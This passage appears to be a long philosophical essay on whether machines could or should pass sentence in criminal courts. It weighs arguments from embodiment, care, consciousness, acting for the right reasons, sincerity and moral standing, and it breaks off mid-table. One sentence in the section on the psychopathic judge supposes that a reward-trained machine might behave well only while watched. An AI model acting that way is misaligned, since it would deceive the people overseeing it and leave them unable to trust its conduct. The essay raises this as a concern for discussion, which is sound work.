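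Posner and Saran point out a problem with using human judges as the model. A machine that matched the judges in the war-crimes experiment would have to let the defendant's character affect its decision and then write an opinion that didn't mention it. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a machine. Engineers would do better to aim for opinions that give the real reasons for a decision, even though the judges' opinions did not.

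### With all four faults repaired

If a machine could draw out the story of the lender's threats, give the same sentence however the clerk words the file, ignore the offender's race and accent, and state the actual reasons for its decision, Moor's main test would favour using it, at least if its sentences served people's goals better than a magistrate's did. Somebody would still have to decide how much mercy should count against deterrence, and which group should bear more of the false alarms. Moor also held that a computer that is not a person cannot be legally or morally responsible for its decisions. He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask what shows that the machine is competent, and why it is better to use it than a person.

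Some cases would also remain in which the best judges disagree and neither answer is better. The judge in these cases cannot be chosen for competence, because by assumption nobody would decide them better than anyone else, so a preference for a human judge cannot be a preference for accuracy. Posner said of such cases in the lecture, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Weizenbaum had granted that computers can flip coins in very sophisticated ways, and he did not want them as judges either.

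## Embodiment and a shared human life

A magistrate choosing between a fine and three months in prison needs some idea of what each would be like for the offender. During those three months, one person might lose a job and another might miss the last summer of a dying parent's life. Many people think that only someone who has lived a human life can weigh such things.

1. To judge a person well, a judge must grasp what prison, hunger, shame or death means to that person.
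2. Grasping this takes a vulnerable body and a human upbringing.
3. Machines have neither.
4. So machines cannot judge people well.

The first premise is hard to deny for sentencing, though it matters less for parking fines. The third is true of any program on a court's server. Most of the dispute is about the second. Weizenbaum defended the part about upbringing when he argued that a computer's socialisation makes it alien to human affairs. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended the part about the body.

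### Dreyfus and the horse race

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper, compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then tried for several hundred years to turn lead into gold without success. He thought programs had done well at tasks with fixed rules and would do badly at everyday ones, such as betting on horses.

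A gambler betting on a horse usually considers its age, past results and jockey. But almost anything could matter, such as an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that examined every fact that might matter would never finish, and one that ruled some out in advance would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. A second program could select the relevant facts for the first, but it would need a third to determine what it should look for, and so on. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they have needs. A need often starts as a vague unease and becomes definite only when something relieves it, so a programmer cannot write it down beforehand.

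In 1965 Dreyfus mentioned the body's role only in a footnote, as a view he would not defend there. He defended it at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). To feel silk, people have to learn how to move a hand across it and what to expect. Learner drivers follow rules slowly and awkwardly until the body takes over. Someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither at first, because the expectation of water shapes what they taste. Dreyfus concluded that recognition of this kind is "possible only for embodied beings".

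The passages most relevant to judging people are by another philosopher, Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes at length. Taylor observed that people have a general grasp of things they do, such as walking or conducting a case in court, and of things they suffer, such as being threatened, jilted or made a fool of in public. This grasp lets them recognise countless ways these can happen without having a list of them. A bettor who reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother died yesterday sees at once that the jockey may ride badly.

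A magistrate might similarly read the file on the offender who stole to pay a debt. The offender may have taken exactly the sum owed, the day before it was due, and left the rest of the cash in the drawer. Anyone who has been afraid of somebody could guess from these details that the offender feared the lender, a motive that a standard form would have no box for.

### What machines can do and what they may do

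In 1965 Dreyfus asked how far a digital computer could manage what children and some animals manage, such as recognising patterns, and expressly set aside whether robots could love or make moral choices. His argument does not show that it is wrong to let a machine judge someone unless one adds that nobody should judge a person without being able to pick out what matters in that person's case. On that premise, it would be acceptable to let a machine judge if it could pick out what matters. Dreyfus's argument therefore supports only a technical-limit objection, although he attributes the limit to the lack of a body.

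His predictions have mostly fared badly. In 1965 he classed using natural language and guessing riddles as "totally intractable" for digital computers. In 1972 he wrote that nobody knew how to begin making a versatile machine that types what people say to it, and that further progress was unlikely. Phones now take dictation, and language models translate, solve riddles and draft judgments. These models run on digital computers and have no bodies. A model told of the death in the jockey's family will readily suggest that the jockey may be off form, although nobody programmed it to connect bereavement with racing.

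Dreyfus did better as a critic of other people's forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty for one to beat the champion. Dreyfus was also right to doubt the method of the time, which was to apply explicit rules to separate facts. Language models learn from examples instead. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer. But he contended that such a computer could not be digital, and the computers that now do these tasks are digital.

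Dreyfus may still have been right about people. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002) he argued that learning and skilful action can be explained without representations in the mind or brain. The success of language models does not refute this, because they need not work as people do. He may also have been right that needs determine which facts are relevant. The models learned from text written by people with bodies, whose needs had shaped what they thought worth mentioning. A model could have picked up a sense of what matters from that text without needing food or safety itself.

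### A body as a way of finding out

The second premise has two readings. On the first, a body is a means to knowledge, as when people learn about hunger by being hungry. But there may be other means, and courts rely on them every day. Most judges have never been in prison, and many have never been poor or seriously ill. They learn about these things from testimony, reports and years of hearing cases, and people don't generally think their lack of firsthand experience disqualifies them.

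A defender of the premise could reply that such a judge has at least missed a meal or spent a night in hospital, and can extrapolate from that. Taylor similarly thought that someone who has ridden horses understands a race better, but that even a city-bred gangster knows something of what it is like to strain to win. On this view, a judge needs some related experience, and every human being has plenty of it.

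Childbirth is a harder case, because a male judge cannot have the experience and may struggle to name anything like it, but he may still have to decide whether a hospital mishandled a birth. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 2009, when it heard a case about school officials who had strip-searched a thirteen-year-old girl. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the court, said publicly that her colleagues had never been a thirteen-year-old girl. Seven of the eight men agreed with her that the search was unconstitutional. Nobody can tell how much her remark influenced them, but they reached that result without ever having been girls. The example also supports having people with different lives on a court, because judges cannot make up for experience they lack until someone notices that it is missing.

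An immortal judge who had read every memoir would know what people say about prison, labour pains and the approach of death. Its most likely mistake would be to treat six months as trivial, as adults forget how long a week is to a child. But it would have read about that mistake and could correct for it. Philosophers disagree about whether written accounts alone could teach it what fear of death feels like. On the first reading, the answer matters to a court only if not knowing that feeling would affect a sentence or the reasons for it.

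A robot with cameras, touch sensors and no stake in its own survival has a body in the engineer's sense. It can detect damage to its arm, but losing the arm would not be bad for it. Few people would think it could understand an offender's fear better than the immortal could. So if having a body helps at all, it is probably because things can go badly for whoever has it, and sensors do not make that possible. Engineers might one day build a machine for which things could go badly. Dreyfus himself assumed that an artificial embodied agent was possible in principle, provided its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

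### A narrow channel

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence uses "embodiment" quite differently, to mean a limit on communication. *Moral Orthoses* (2019) connects his idea to machine ethics. Marius Dorobantu, then a doctoral student in theology, wrote the paper with Yorick Wilks, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence.

Lawrence's embodiment factor compares how fast something can compute with how fast it can communicate. Simulating a human brain would take very roughly 10¹⁸ calculations a second, yet a person can convey at most about 60 bits of information in that time. A desktop computer makes about 10¹⁰ calculations a second, and computers can send about 10⁹ bits. Dividing the first figure by the second gives:

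- **Person:** 10¹⁸ ÷ 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations for each bit communicated
- **Desktop computer:** 10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁹ = 10 calculations for each bit communicated

Lawrence calls people "locked-in intelligences". They can say so little that they have to choose their words well. The brain therefore rehearses how a listener will take a remark and what the listener thinks of the speaker. Lawrence suggests this pressure led humans to develop an understanding of other minds, and perhaps consciousness of their own. A computer, by contrast, can simply send the data. Dorobantu and Wilks conclude that embodying a machine could mean deliberately restricting its bandwidth or its access to data. It could also mean giving it an actual body, perhaps of silicon, through which to deal with people.

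The evidence for this is thin. Humans and computers differ in their embodiment factors and in how efficiently they learn, but they also differ in many other ways, and comparing only two kinds of thing can't show which difference matters. Language models have since become fairly good at predicting how a remark will strike someone, although nobody narrowed their channels. Lawrence might still claim them as support, because the sentences they learned from came through the human channel. The theory also gives no role to hunger or death, so if it is correct, a machine could come to understand a defendant's mind without being vulnerable to anything.

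### Sharing the human lot

On the second reading, a vulnerable life is part of what makes someone fit to judge, whether or not it teaches them anything, so the immortal's memoirs do not help. The immortal may know exactly what a twenty-year sentence means to someone with perhaps forty years left, but it has never had a limited number of years itself. People sometimes have the same objection to commanders who order attacks from a safe headquarters, even when the orders are sound.

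This reading excludes the robot as well as the immortal. Its implications for human judges depend on how broadly we describe the life they must share with the people they judge. If a judge must have faced what the person judged has faced, a man cannot hear the childbirth case, and a judge who has never been poor cannot sentence the debtor. Hardly anyone would accept that. If a judge need only be able to suffer, depend on others and die, both of them qualify, but so does the visitor from another planet, provided the visitor gets ill, needs company and has only one life. The objection is then about capacities. Anyone who wants to exclude such a visitor must say that the life has to be human, which makes the objection about membership.

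Mortality may matter less than it first seems. If medicine stopped a human judge from ageing, or even from dying, few people would want that judge removed. Perhaps they would think it enough that the judge had once lived with ordinary fears. Or perhaps they had objected to an immortal judge because it was never one of us, and its immortality only made that more obvious.

### The mechanical magistrate

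In the late 1990s Henry Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, used an imaginary mechanical magistrate to ask what people want from a judge. The machine has no friends or enemies in court, never suffers from indigestion or a bad night's sleep, and remembers every statute and precedent. But Thompson thought that people submit to judgment partly because they assume that the judge takes responsibility for it. El Niño is responsible for storms only in the sense that it causes them. A magistrate must also be able to take responsibility for a decision, and so must be a moral agent.

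Thompson then asked how anything becomes a moral agent. Children seem to do it by taking part in a community of moral agents, who set an example and instruct them. We let children take part before they are moral agents because we were once like them and became moral agents ourselves. We have no such evidence about a machine. It would need to join the community to become a moral agent, but we would want proof that it could become one before letting it join. Thompson concluded that we want compassionate computers rather than dispassionate ones, and that they would have to grow up with us and so share our values.

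In this argument, having a human body in common gives people a reason to trust a child's potential. The body doesn't have to teach the child anything or itself qualify the child to judge, so other evidence could replace it, such as a machine's long record of admitting and correcting its mistakes. People have also let language models into homes, schools and offices without waiting for proof, so machines have some chance to build such a record before they are trusted. Still, a machine that people use every day has not grown up among them as a child does. Nobody expects a child to become trustworthy merely by answering questions. Parents give children small duties and hold them to account, and nobody has a settled way of doing that with a machine.

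### The Vatican's version

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of its departments, is a prominent recent statement of the embodied view. It argues that human intelligence grows through physical and psychological development, and that sensations, emotions, relationships and personal history shape this growth. AI lacks a body and learns from data, though the note acknowledges that this data includes recorded human experience. People can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and "no device, working solely with data, can measure up". The note advises caution about delegating social and economic judgments to algorithms, partly because they may leave no room for mercy or for the hope that people can change. It is stricter about medicine, saying that decisions about a patient's treatment should never be delegated to AI.

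Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes the same view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. In a passage quoted in the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas. Safeguarding the Human in the Digital Age*, he writes that AI systems "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He adds that humanity often flourishes through its limitations. Lawrence also thinks that people owe a great deal to their limits, but he is referring specifically to the limit of sixty bits a second.

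The note's claim that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment describes a technical limit. Its contrast between data and experience is a stronger claim, but it applies only to a device that works solely with data. Six years earlier, Dorobantu and Wilks had published the best reply to this stronger claim, suggesting that a machine might have a body and relationships of its own. They accepted that only humans were ethical agents at the time, but rejected the view that only humans could be.

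This reply does not address the Vatican's most basic reason. The note also says that only a human being is truly a moral agent, with freedom and a conscience, and it attributes free will to the soul. A robot that lived among people for thirty years, fell ill and reconciled with its friends would still have no soul in this sense, so the body is not decisive for anyone who accepts the doctrine. Those who do not accept it are left with the argument from experience, to which Dorobantu and Wilks have an answer.

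Christians also have a reason to doubt that every judge needs a body, since they believe God judges everyone. But in the Gospel of John, Jesus receives authority to judge "because he is the Son of Man", and some readers think this means he judges as someone who has lived a human life. An all-knowing judge would not need a human life to find anything out, so on that interpretation the verse supports the second reading.

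### The price of insisting on a shared life

The first reading fails the equal-performance test, because a machine that matched the best judge must somehow have obtained the knowledge a body was supposed to provide, or at least as much of it as the case requires. The second reading passes because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

This view has a drawback. By assumption, a human judge would give no better sentence, so insisting on one does not make the sentence more accurate. Real courts also have queues, and if the machine could hear the case tomorrow but the human judge only in eight months, someone would have to explain to an offender in custody why it is worth waiting for a judge who can fall ill. The drawback is greater still if the available judge is tired or careless.

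The second reading also needs a reason why sharing a human life should matter apart from what it teaches. Ensuring that the judge cares about the offender is not such a reason, because a human life is neither necessary for caring, as the visitor shows, nor sufficient, as an uncaring magistrate shows. If the reason is instead that a judge who has never suffered is not one of us, then the body matters only as a sign of membership. A shared life does have at least one value of its own, because a human judge can truthfully tell a frightened offender, "I know what it is to be afraid," and a machine that had never been afraid could not. Some offenders would value hearing this, but probably not enough to accept eight months in a cell beforehand.

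## Care, consciousness and judging for the right reasons

A judge who has never been afraid might still care what happens to a frightened offender. Many people who would accept a judge that had never lived a human life would still reject one that didn't care, and they assume that machines don't care.

Care, in a judge, means being concerned about the person judged and about getting the verdict right. It is easy to confuse with empathy, which has two forms. Cognitive empathy is working out what somebody else feels, and affective empathy is feeling it too. A swindler needs cognitive empathy but does not care about the victim. Affective empathy is closer to care, but a magistrate who found an offender's distress unbearable might hurry through the case to escape it. Care is not quite an emotion either, because parents care about their children even while asleep. A program can also appear concerned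 without caring, as the chatbot ELIZA did by turning people's sentences into questions.

Some effects of care are visible in a judge's work. A judge who cares about an offender who stole to pay a debt will want to know why the offender took exactly the sum owed. The same judge would be upset to learn a year later that the sentence had rested on a clerk's mistake, but that reaction might never show in any judgment.

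### Computers that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. He was explaining why programs could not understand stories. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, repeats one of his examples. Khoja looks down a well, sees the moon and thinks it has fallen in. He lowers a hook, which catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose and he lands on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back.

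To get the joke, a reader has to keep track of what Khoja thinks is going on. Haugeland thought that some understanding goes deeper and needs a sense of self, which experiences can diminish or enlarge. A judge who discovers that an innocent person went to prison may feel diminished by it, but on Haugeland's view a computer could not, because it has no sense of self.

In the Eurozine interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland compared his treatment of early language programs with John Searle's. Haugeland had tried to explain why the programs failed, while Searle argued that they would have understood nothing even if they had worked beautifully. Searle's argument would therefore still apply if programs performed as well as people, but an explanation of why they fail would not. Language models can now explain why the story of Khoja is funny. If they still don't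 give a damn, then explaining the joke doesn't require giving a damn.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith built a theory of judgment on Haugeland's remark. Smith calls what computers do "reckoning". Thomas Hobbes had used the word for thought in general, writing in 1651 that "reasoning is but reckoning", which Haugeland considered the earliest expression of the idea that thinking is computation. Smith disagrees that all thought is reckoning. For him, judgment is dispassionate deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation.

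Smith thought that to judge, a machine would have to direct its thinking at the world itself and know that its representations may be wrong. It would have to reject results that cannot be true and give up categories that do not fit. It would also have to care about getting things right, with something at stake. He thought neither older rule-based programs nor machine learning had achieved this, but he did not claim that no machine ever could.

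Suppose the file in the debt case lists a burglary conviction from two years before the offender was born. A machine that only reckons might add it to the record and lengthen the sentence, while a judge would realise that the conviction belongs to somebody else. Engineers could make the machine compare dates, but nobody can list every way a file may be wrong, and Smith would expect only someone who cares about the facts to keep looking for errors.

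That is a prediction about performance, much like Wallach's claim that good moral judgment across many contexts requires consciousness. A machine that caught such mistakes as reliably as the best judge would be evidence against the prediction. Smith could reply that this machine must have begun to care, in which case he would have no objection to it. His word "dispassionate" also allows a judge to care about getting a case right while feeling little towards the offender.

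### Right decisions for no reason

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons are objectionable because machines cannot act for the right reasons. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, separates this from another argument in their paper, that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules and that machines can only follow rules. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that if rules are the problem, it lies in how people program machines, not in what machines feel. Dancy had already suggested that networks could learn judgment from cases, without principles.

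The argument from reasons is harder to answer with better engineering. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) rejects the argument, but explains that it grants that machines might one day make moral decisions just as good as ours. Adapted to a criminal court, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who makes a grave decision about a person ought to make it for the right reasons.
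2. To act for a reason, one must treat some fact as counting in favour of the act, which takes a state of mind such as a belief or a desire.
3. Machines have no such states of mind.
4. So a machine never sentences anyone for the right reasons, even when the sentence is correct.
5. So there is a serious moral objection to letting a machine pass sentence.

Purves and his colleagues did not think that this objection always wins. If machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers, that might outweigh it.

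They support the moral premise with two imaginary soldiers. One fights in a just war and obeys all its rules, but does so out of hatred for the enemy's race. The other is a sociopath who obeys the same rules but never counts anyone's suffering as a reason against anything. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to fight.

A machine is a poor match for the racist because it has no hatred. It is closer to the sociopath, who does right without any moral reason. Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, argues that real soldiers also fall short of the ideal of acting for the right reasons, and that a weapon which cannot act for the wrong reason may be morally preferable to troops who will probably act for the right one. Courts face the same problem with human judges. For example, a magistrate may add a month to a sentence because the offender was insolent,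 but cite deterrence in the written judgment.

Madock tries to show that the argument leads to an absurd conclusion by imagining a war between two armies of machines, fought in an empty zone, whose result everyone accepts. Nobody dies, but the weapons still do not act for reasons, so the argument seems to condemn the best war there could be. This objection is too quick, because the argument concerns grave decisions about people, and a machine that destroys another machine has not made one. The argument still applies in a criminal court, where the defendant is always a person.

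Someone other than the machine might supply the reasons. A soldier can carry out an order without knowing its purpose, and the commander's reasons may be good enough for both of them. Legislators could likewise have excellent reasons for the rules a machine applies, and those reasons are probably enough for a parking fine. But the sentence in the debt case depends on what the lender threatened to do, which the legislators didn't know when they wrote the rules.

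The claim that machines have no beliefs or desires is also open to dispute. Semler points out that most beliefs do not feel like anything. A traveller who takes a passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but has no particular sensation of believing it. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard need not feel like anything either. If a belief is a state that guides action in the right way, a machine could have one.

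Two of the original three later defended the objection differently. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, argues that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, because machines cannot understand the value of human life. If understanding is what counts, soldiers should extend the same permission to a visitor from another planet who understood that value. If they would refuse, the objection now rests on the attacker's standing rather than its understanding.

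### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a creature could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms cannot be moral agents for the same reason.

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
2. To act for a moral reason, one has to understand why it matters, including what it means to hurt someone.
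3. Nobody can understand this without having felt some pain or pleasure.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

This becomes an objection to machine judges if only moral agents should judge people.

Suppose a zombie is standing on someone's foot. The person says it hurts and asks the zombie to stop, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason the person gave, since it has never been in pain. For an algorithm, values can at most be items on a list with numerical weights. Véliz requires a moral agent to know roughly what pain is like, but not to have felt every kind of pain.

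Véliz admits to having no proof that algorithms feel nothing, but says the same of rocks, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel. The more interesting disagreement is whether understanding requires feeling. Semler thinks a machine could learn nearly everything about pain from the outside, including that people want it to stop, that it changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad, and that this would be enough for the machine to know its obligations. People know it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although they have no idea what being a hurt octopus is like. And someone who has only felt ordinary sadness should not assume they know what depression is like.

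The octopus example supports Semler's argument less than it appears to. People who have been in pain can suppose that the octopus feels something similar, but a being that had never felt anything could not. Semler also concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the possibility of such understanding is partly speculative. But Véliz still needs to explain what having felt a little pain adds for someone who already knows everything else. It may add a sense of how much six months in a cell matters. If so, we would expect a judge who has felt pain to give different prison sentences from one who has not.

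Véliz and Semler also disagree about motivation. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. On this view, no option matters more than another to a being without feelings. Semler replies that an unfeeling agent could still want people to do well. It might even want less for itself than people do, since it would get no pleasure from having what it wanted.

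Whether a machine can be moved by its own moral judgments matters less in court. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the place "where thought becomes practical", and a person who judged cruelty wrong but felt no pull against it would seem not to have grasped the idea. But when a court passes sentence, officers take the offender to prison whether or not the sentence moved the judge, so a sentencing machine that reaches the right verdict does not also need the will to carry it out.

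Semler ends by considering robot judges, and argues that critics have to show why an agent that understands and responds to moral reasons, but feels nothing, should not pass sentence. Semler doesn't think it is enough to say that robot judges lack consciousness and therefore are not moral agents.

### The psychopath and the tired magistrate

Suppose a psychopath becomes a judge, passes the right sentence in every case, and gives the written reasons the best judges would give. The judge works this carefully because it wins admiration, and does not care at all what happens to the offenders.

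Real psychopaths can often tell what other people feel without sharing it. Véliz argues that because they feel no guilt or sympathy, they cannot appreciate morality and so are not full moral agents. They do feel pain, though perhaps less than most people, so Véliz concludes that being able to feel is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their difficulty may lie in governing themselves rationally.

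If only those who care should judge, a judge who is fair only to be admired should be removed. Many people would agree, but some of them would be worried that he might stop being fair once a bribe was worth more to him. A machine has no use for a bribe, but if its makers trained it by rewarding answers they approved of, it might behave well only while somebody was checking. The equal-performance test sets this worry aside by supposing that both will keep giving good sentences. The only remaining complaint is that the offender's life does not matter to whoever is passing sentence.

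English judges swear to do right to everyone "without fear or favour, affection or ill will". The oath commits them to one part of care, getting the verdict right, but does not require them to feel anything for the people in front of them. It forbids them to let affection influence their decisions.

Suppose a magistrate at the end of a long day applies the law correctly to the debt case and feels nothing about it. Hardly anyone would call the ruling defective. The obvious explanation is that the magistrate still cares, just as a parent still cares about a child while asleep, and would become alert if something in the file looked wrong. Semler makes a similar distinction between having a capacity and using it on a particular occasion.

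This explanation is a problem for someone who objects to machines judging people. If the magistrate's care matters because it would lead them to notice a problem, a machine that noticed the same problems would protect the offender just as well. If it matters even when there is nothing to notice, the offender must somehow benefit from a concern that the magistrate neither felt nor acted on that afternoon.

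### Whether empathy makes judges worse

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy, in the sense of feeling what others feel, to a spotlight. It shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark, and people tend to point it at those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves. Bloom discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants who imagined the feelings of a seriously ill girl called Sheri were more willing to move her up a waiting list, ahead of children in greater need.

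The philosopher Jesse Prinz, who denies that morality requires empathy, cites a mock-jury study in which defendants who looked sad received lighter sentences and sad victims led to heavier ones. In the debt case, the offender is in the courtroom, while the colleagues who went unpaid because of the theft may be at work. A judge without affective empathy would not favour whoever was in the room. Semler reports a similar argument by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that weapons without fear or frustration might behave more ethically than soldiers.

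But a machine may copy the bias without having the feeling. Models learn from what people have written and decided, so if people favoured defendants who looked sorry, a model may too. This is one possible reason Llama 4 Scout favoured the remorseful defendant in Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment.

Bloom's argument is also compatible with care. He recommends compassion, by which he means wanting people to do well, without sharing their pain. A compassionate judge would ask about the unpaid colleagues because they matter too, whether or not they came to court. Someone who cared about nobody would have no motive to correct the bias.

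DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, uses "empathy" to mean the ability to recognise that others have needs of their own, which a machine could have more easily. A robot might detect distress from posture and tone of voice if it could tell people from objects. Swindlers can detect distress too, so DeBaets adds that designers must also design the robot to pursue the good. They would have to do this without making it too reluctant to cause distress, because a sentence that distresses an offender may still be right.

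### When care makes no difference to the verdict

These arguments all face the same dilemma. If care affects a judge's verdicts and reasons, a machine without it will do worse. The objection is then technical, because engineers could try to give the machine care or find another way to get the same results, as Wallach and Allen proposed for the suprarational faculties. But if care makes no difference to verdicts or reasons, the machine does the job just as well without it, and critics have to explain why its absence matters.

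Critics of autonomous weapons have made both sorts of claim, and Heller (2023) describes and rejects both in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Some critics say that machines will never comply with the law of war because they cannot feel compassion. Others say that a decision to kill requires a combatant who suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. A weapon that complied perfectly would refute the claim about compassion but not the claim about suffering.

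Véliz's case is partly a prediction about how machines will perform. A programmer who wanted a machine to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but the machine would eventually face a case that nobody had foreseen. Like Dreyfus's doubts about explicit rules, this objection applies better to older programs than to language models, which approve of vaccinating a crying child. Language models make other moral mistakes, but engineers can try to fix each one.

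Alan Turing considered objections of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". He listed things people said no machine would ever do, such as be kind, tell right from wrong, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. People seldom gave reasons for these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes.

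Turing also suspected that many of these objections were really about consciousness. He wrote that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things would not make much of an impression, because people would think any mechanical method "rather base". Weizenbaum's later complaint fits this description closely, since he granted that computers might reach correct verdicts but objected to the grounds for those verdicts.

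Some critics said openly that a machine must feel. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could be sure that other people think either, and that we politely assume they do. Likewise, an offender cannot check whether a magistrate or a machine feels concern. But this argument is about what we can know. A wife can reasonably want her husband to love her even if she may never find out whether he does or only behaves as if he did.

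*Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* describes an irony in the history of such arguments. People used to deny that animals had minds because animals could not do things like mathematics. Machines can calculate, but people deny that they have minds because they lack the emotions and senses that animals have. This may suggest that people choose the test after deciding whom to exclude, but a test chosen for that reason could still be the right one.

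### Motive and sincerity

The critics' best answer to the dilemma is that people want more from one another than good outcomes. The philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum give the example of a man who brings Mary flowers. The flowers are the same whether he wants to cheer her up or make her boyfriend jealous, but he is generous only in the first case, and Mary would care why he brought them.

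Weizenbaum had a similar thought about therapy. His friend Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) reports in a tribute, *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason*, that Weizenbaum called it cheating to use ELIZA as a therapist, because a therapist must understand the client's situation and a computer without feelings cannot. The charge of cheating applies if the client believes that the program understands, but not if the client knows what the program is. Similarly, a court could avoid deceiving an offender by forbidding its machine to write that the offender's story had moved it, but the offender would still have no judge who cared.

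Fuchs-Kittowski also recalls that Weizenbaum saw no reason why a computer fed many good poems should not produce another beautiful one. Weizenbaum thought poets were different because they wanted to tell us something. A criminal sentence also conveys that the offender did wrong, and how seriously. We usually think a reproach is sincere only if the person making it cares about the wrong. It is doubtful that a machine that cares about nothing could reproach anyone, even if it could print the words.

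One reply is that the reproach comes from the court, just as a printed speeding fine expresses the law's disapproval without the printer having to disapprove. This reply works for speeding because the legislature has already decided what to say to everyone who drives at that speed. In the debt case, somebody has to decide how far the lender's threats excuse the theft. If only the machine has decided that, no person means that part of the message. A magistrate could read the machine's reasons and sincerely adopt them, but then the magistrate would be judging the offender and the machine would only be making a recommendation.

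Sincerity matters more in some verdicts than in others. A taxpayer disputing a bill mostly wants the right figure. An offender who begs for mercy wants somebody to take pity, and a shorter sentence from a machine might not seem like mercy. Many offenders would still accept it, but they could value sincerity and simply value freedom more.

The objection from sincerity is thus a form of the complaint that the machine does not care. It also applies to the psychopathic judge, because some people lack the capacity to care.

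### Whether a machine could care

Whether the objection will always apply to machines depends on what mental states are. Functionalists hold that a state counts as fear or belief because of the role it plays, including what causes it and what behaviour it produces, so it could occur in chips as well as in neurons. Semler's 2025 paper takes this approach to beliefs, desires and moral concepts, but allows that a machine with all of these might feel nothing. A more thorough functionalist would say that a machine organised in the right way would have feelings too.

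Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on the biology of living creatures. Searle, who named the view, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), arguing that experience is closely tied to how a living body keeps itself alive, so computation alone is unlikely to produce it. Véliz is sympathetic to this idea. On this account, a heart that beats faster when we are excited is part of what makes us feel as we do.

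Opinion is divided on whether any present AI model is conscious.

If thorough functionalism is right, the objection that machines do not care could stop applying as they improve. A machine that kept asking about the offender's circumstances, gave weight to the answers and revised its approach when a sentence turned out badly might really care. If biological naturalism is right, the objection holds against any program on ordinary chips, however well it sentences offenders, though perhaps not against a machine grown from living cells. Neither theory shows that a judge has to care, so a biological naturalist could be certain that a machine felt nothing and still accept it as a judge.

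Making a machine that cared would create a new problem. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, observe that people worry about robots without empathy making moral decisions, but that robots with richer minds might have moral standing, which would make it troubling to create them to do our bidding. Madock finds a similar problem with weapons, because there is no point in sending a machine to war in a soldier's place once it deserves as much consideration as the soldier. A caring machine would still be useful to a court, because it might work through cases faster than any magistrate. But it might also mind sending people to prison all day, and a court that had insisted on a judge who cared would find it hard to justify ignoring that.

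## The standing to judge, and what the person judged is owed

An offender might admit the theft, think the sentence fair, believe that whoever passed it cared, and still ask, "Who are you to judge me?" People usually say this to hypocrites and busybodies. If a machine passed sentence in the debt case, the offender could ask the same question, and giving the machine real feelings or making its sentences better would do little to answer it.

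The offender is disputing the machine's standing. But people use "moral standing" to mean at least four things, and a machine could have some of them without the others.

### Four things called moral standing

A newborn baby has moral status, because its interests count for their own sake. But it cannot do wrong, blame anyone or pass sentence.

Moral agency is the ability to act on moral reasons and be responsible for the result. Companies may have it without moral status. A company can break a promise and deserve blame for it, but hardly anyone thinks bankruptcy is bad for the company itself the way illness is bad for a baby. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* compares companies with AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society.

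Standing to blame is an entitlement to hold a particular person to account for a particular wrong. The employer in the debt case has this standing but lacks the legal authority to fine the thief. A red traffic light has something like legal authority, since a driver who ignores the light breaks the law, but it has no interests and no standing to blame anybody.

| | Moral status | Moral agency | Standing to blame the thief | Legal authority |
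|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company with no link to the theft | No | Arguably | No | No |
| The employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
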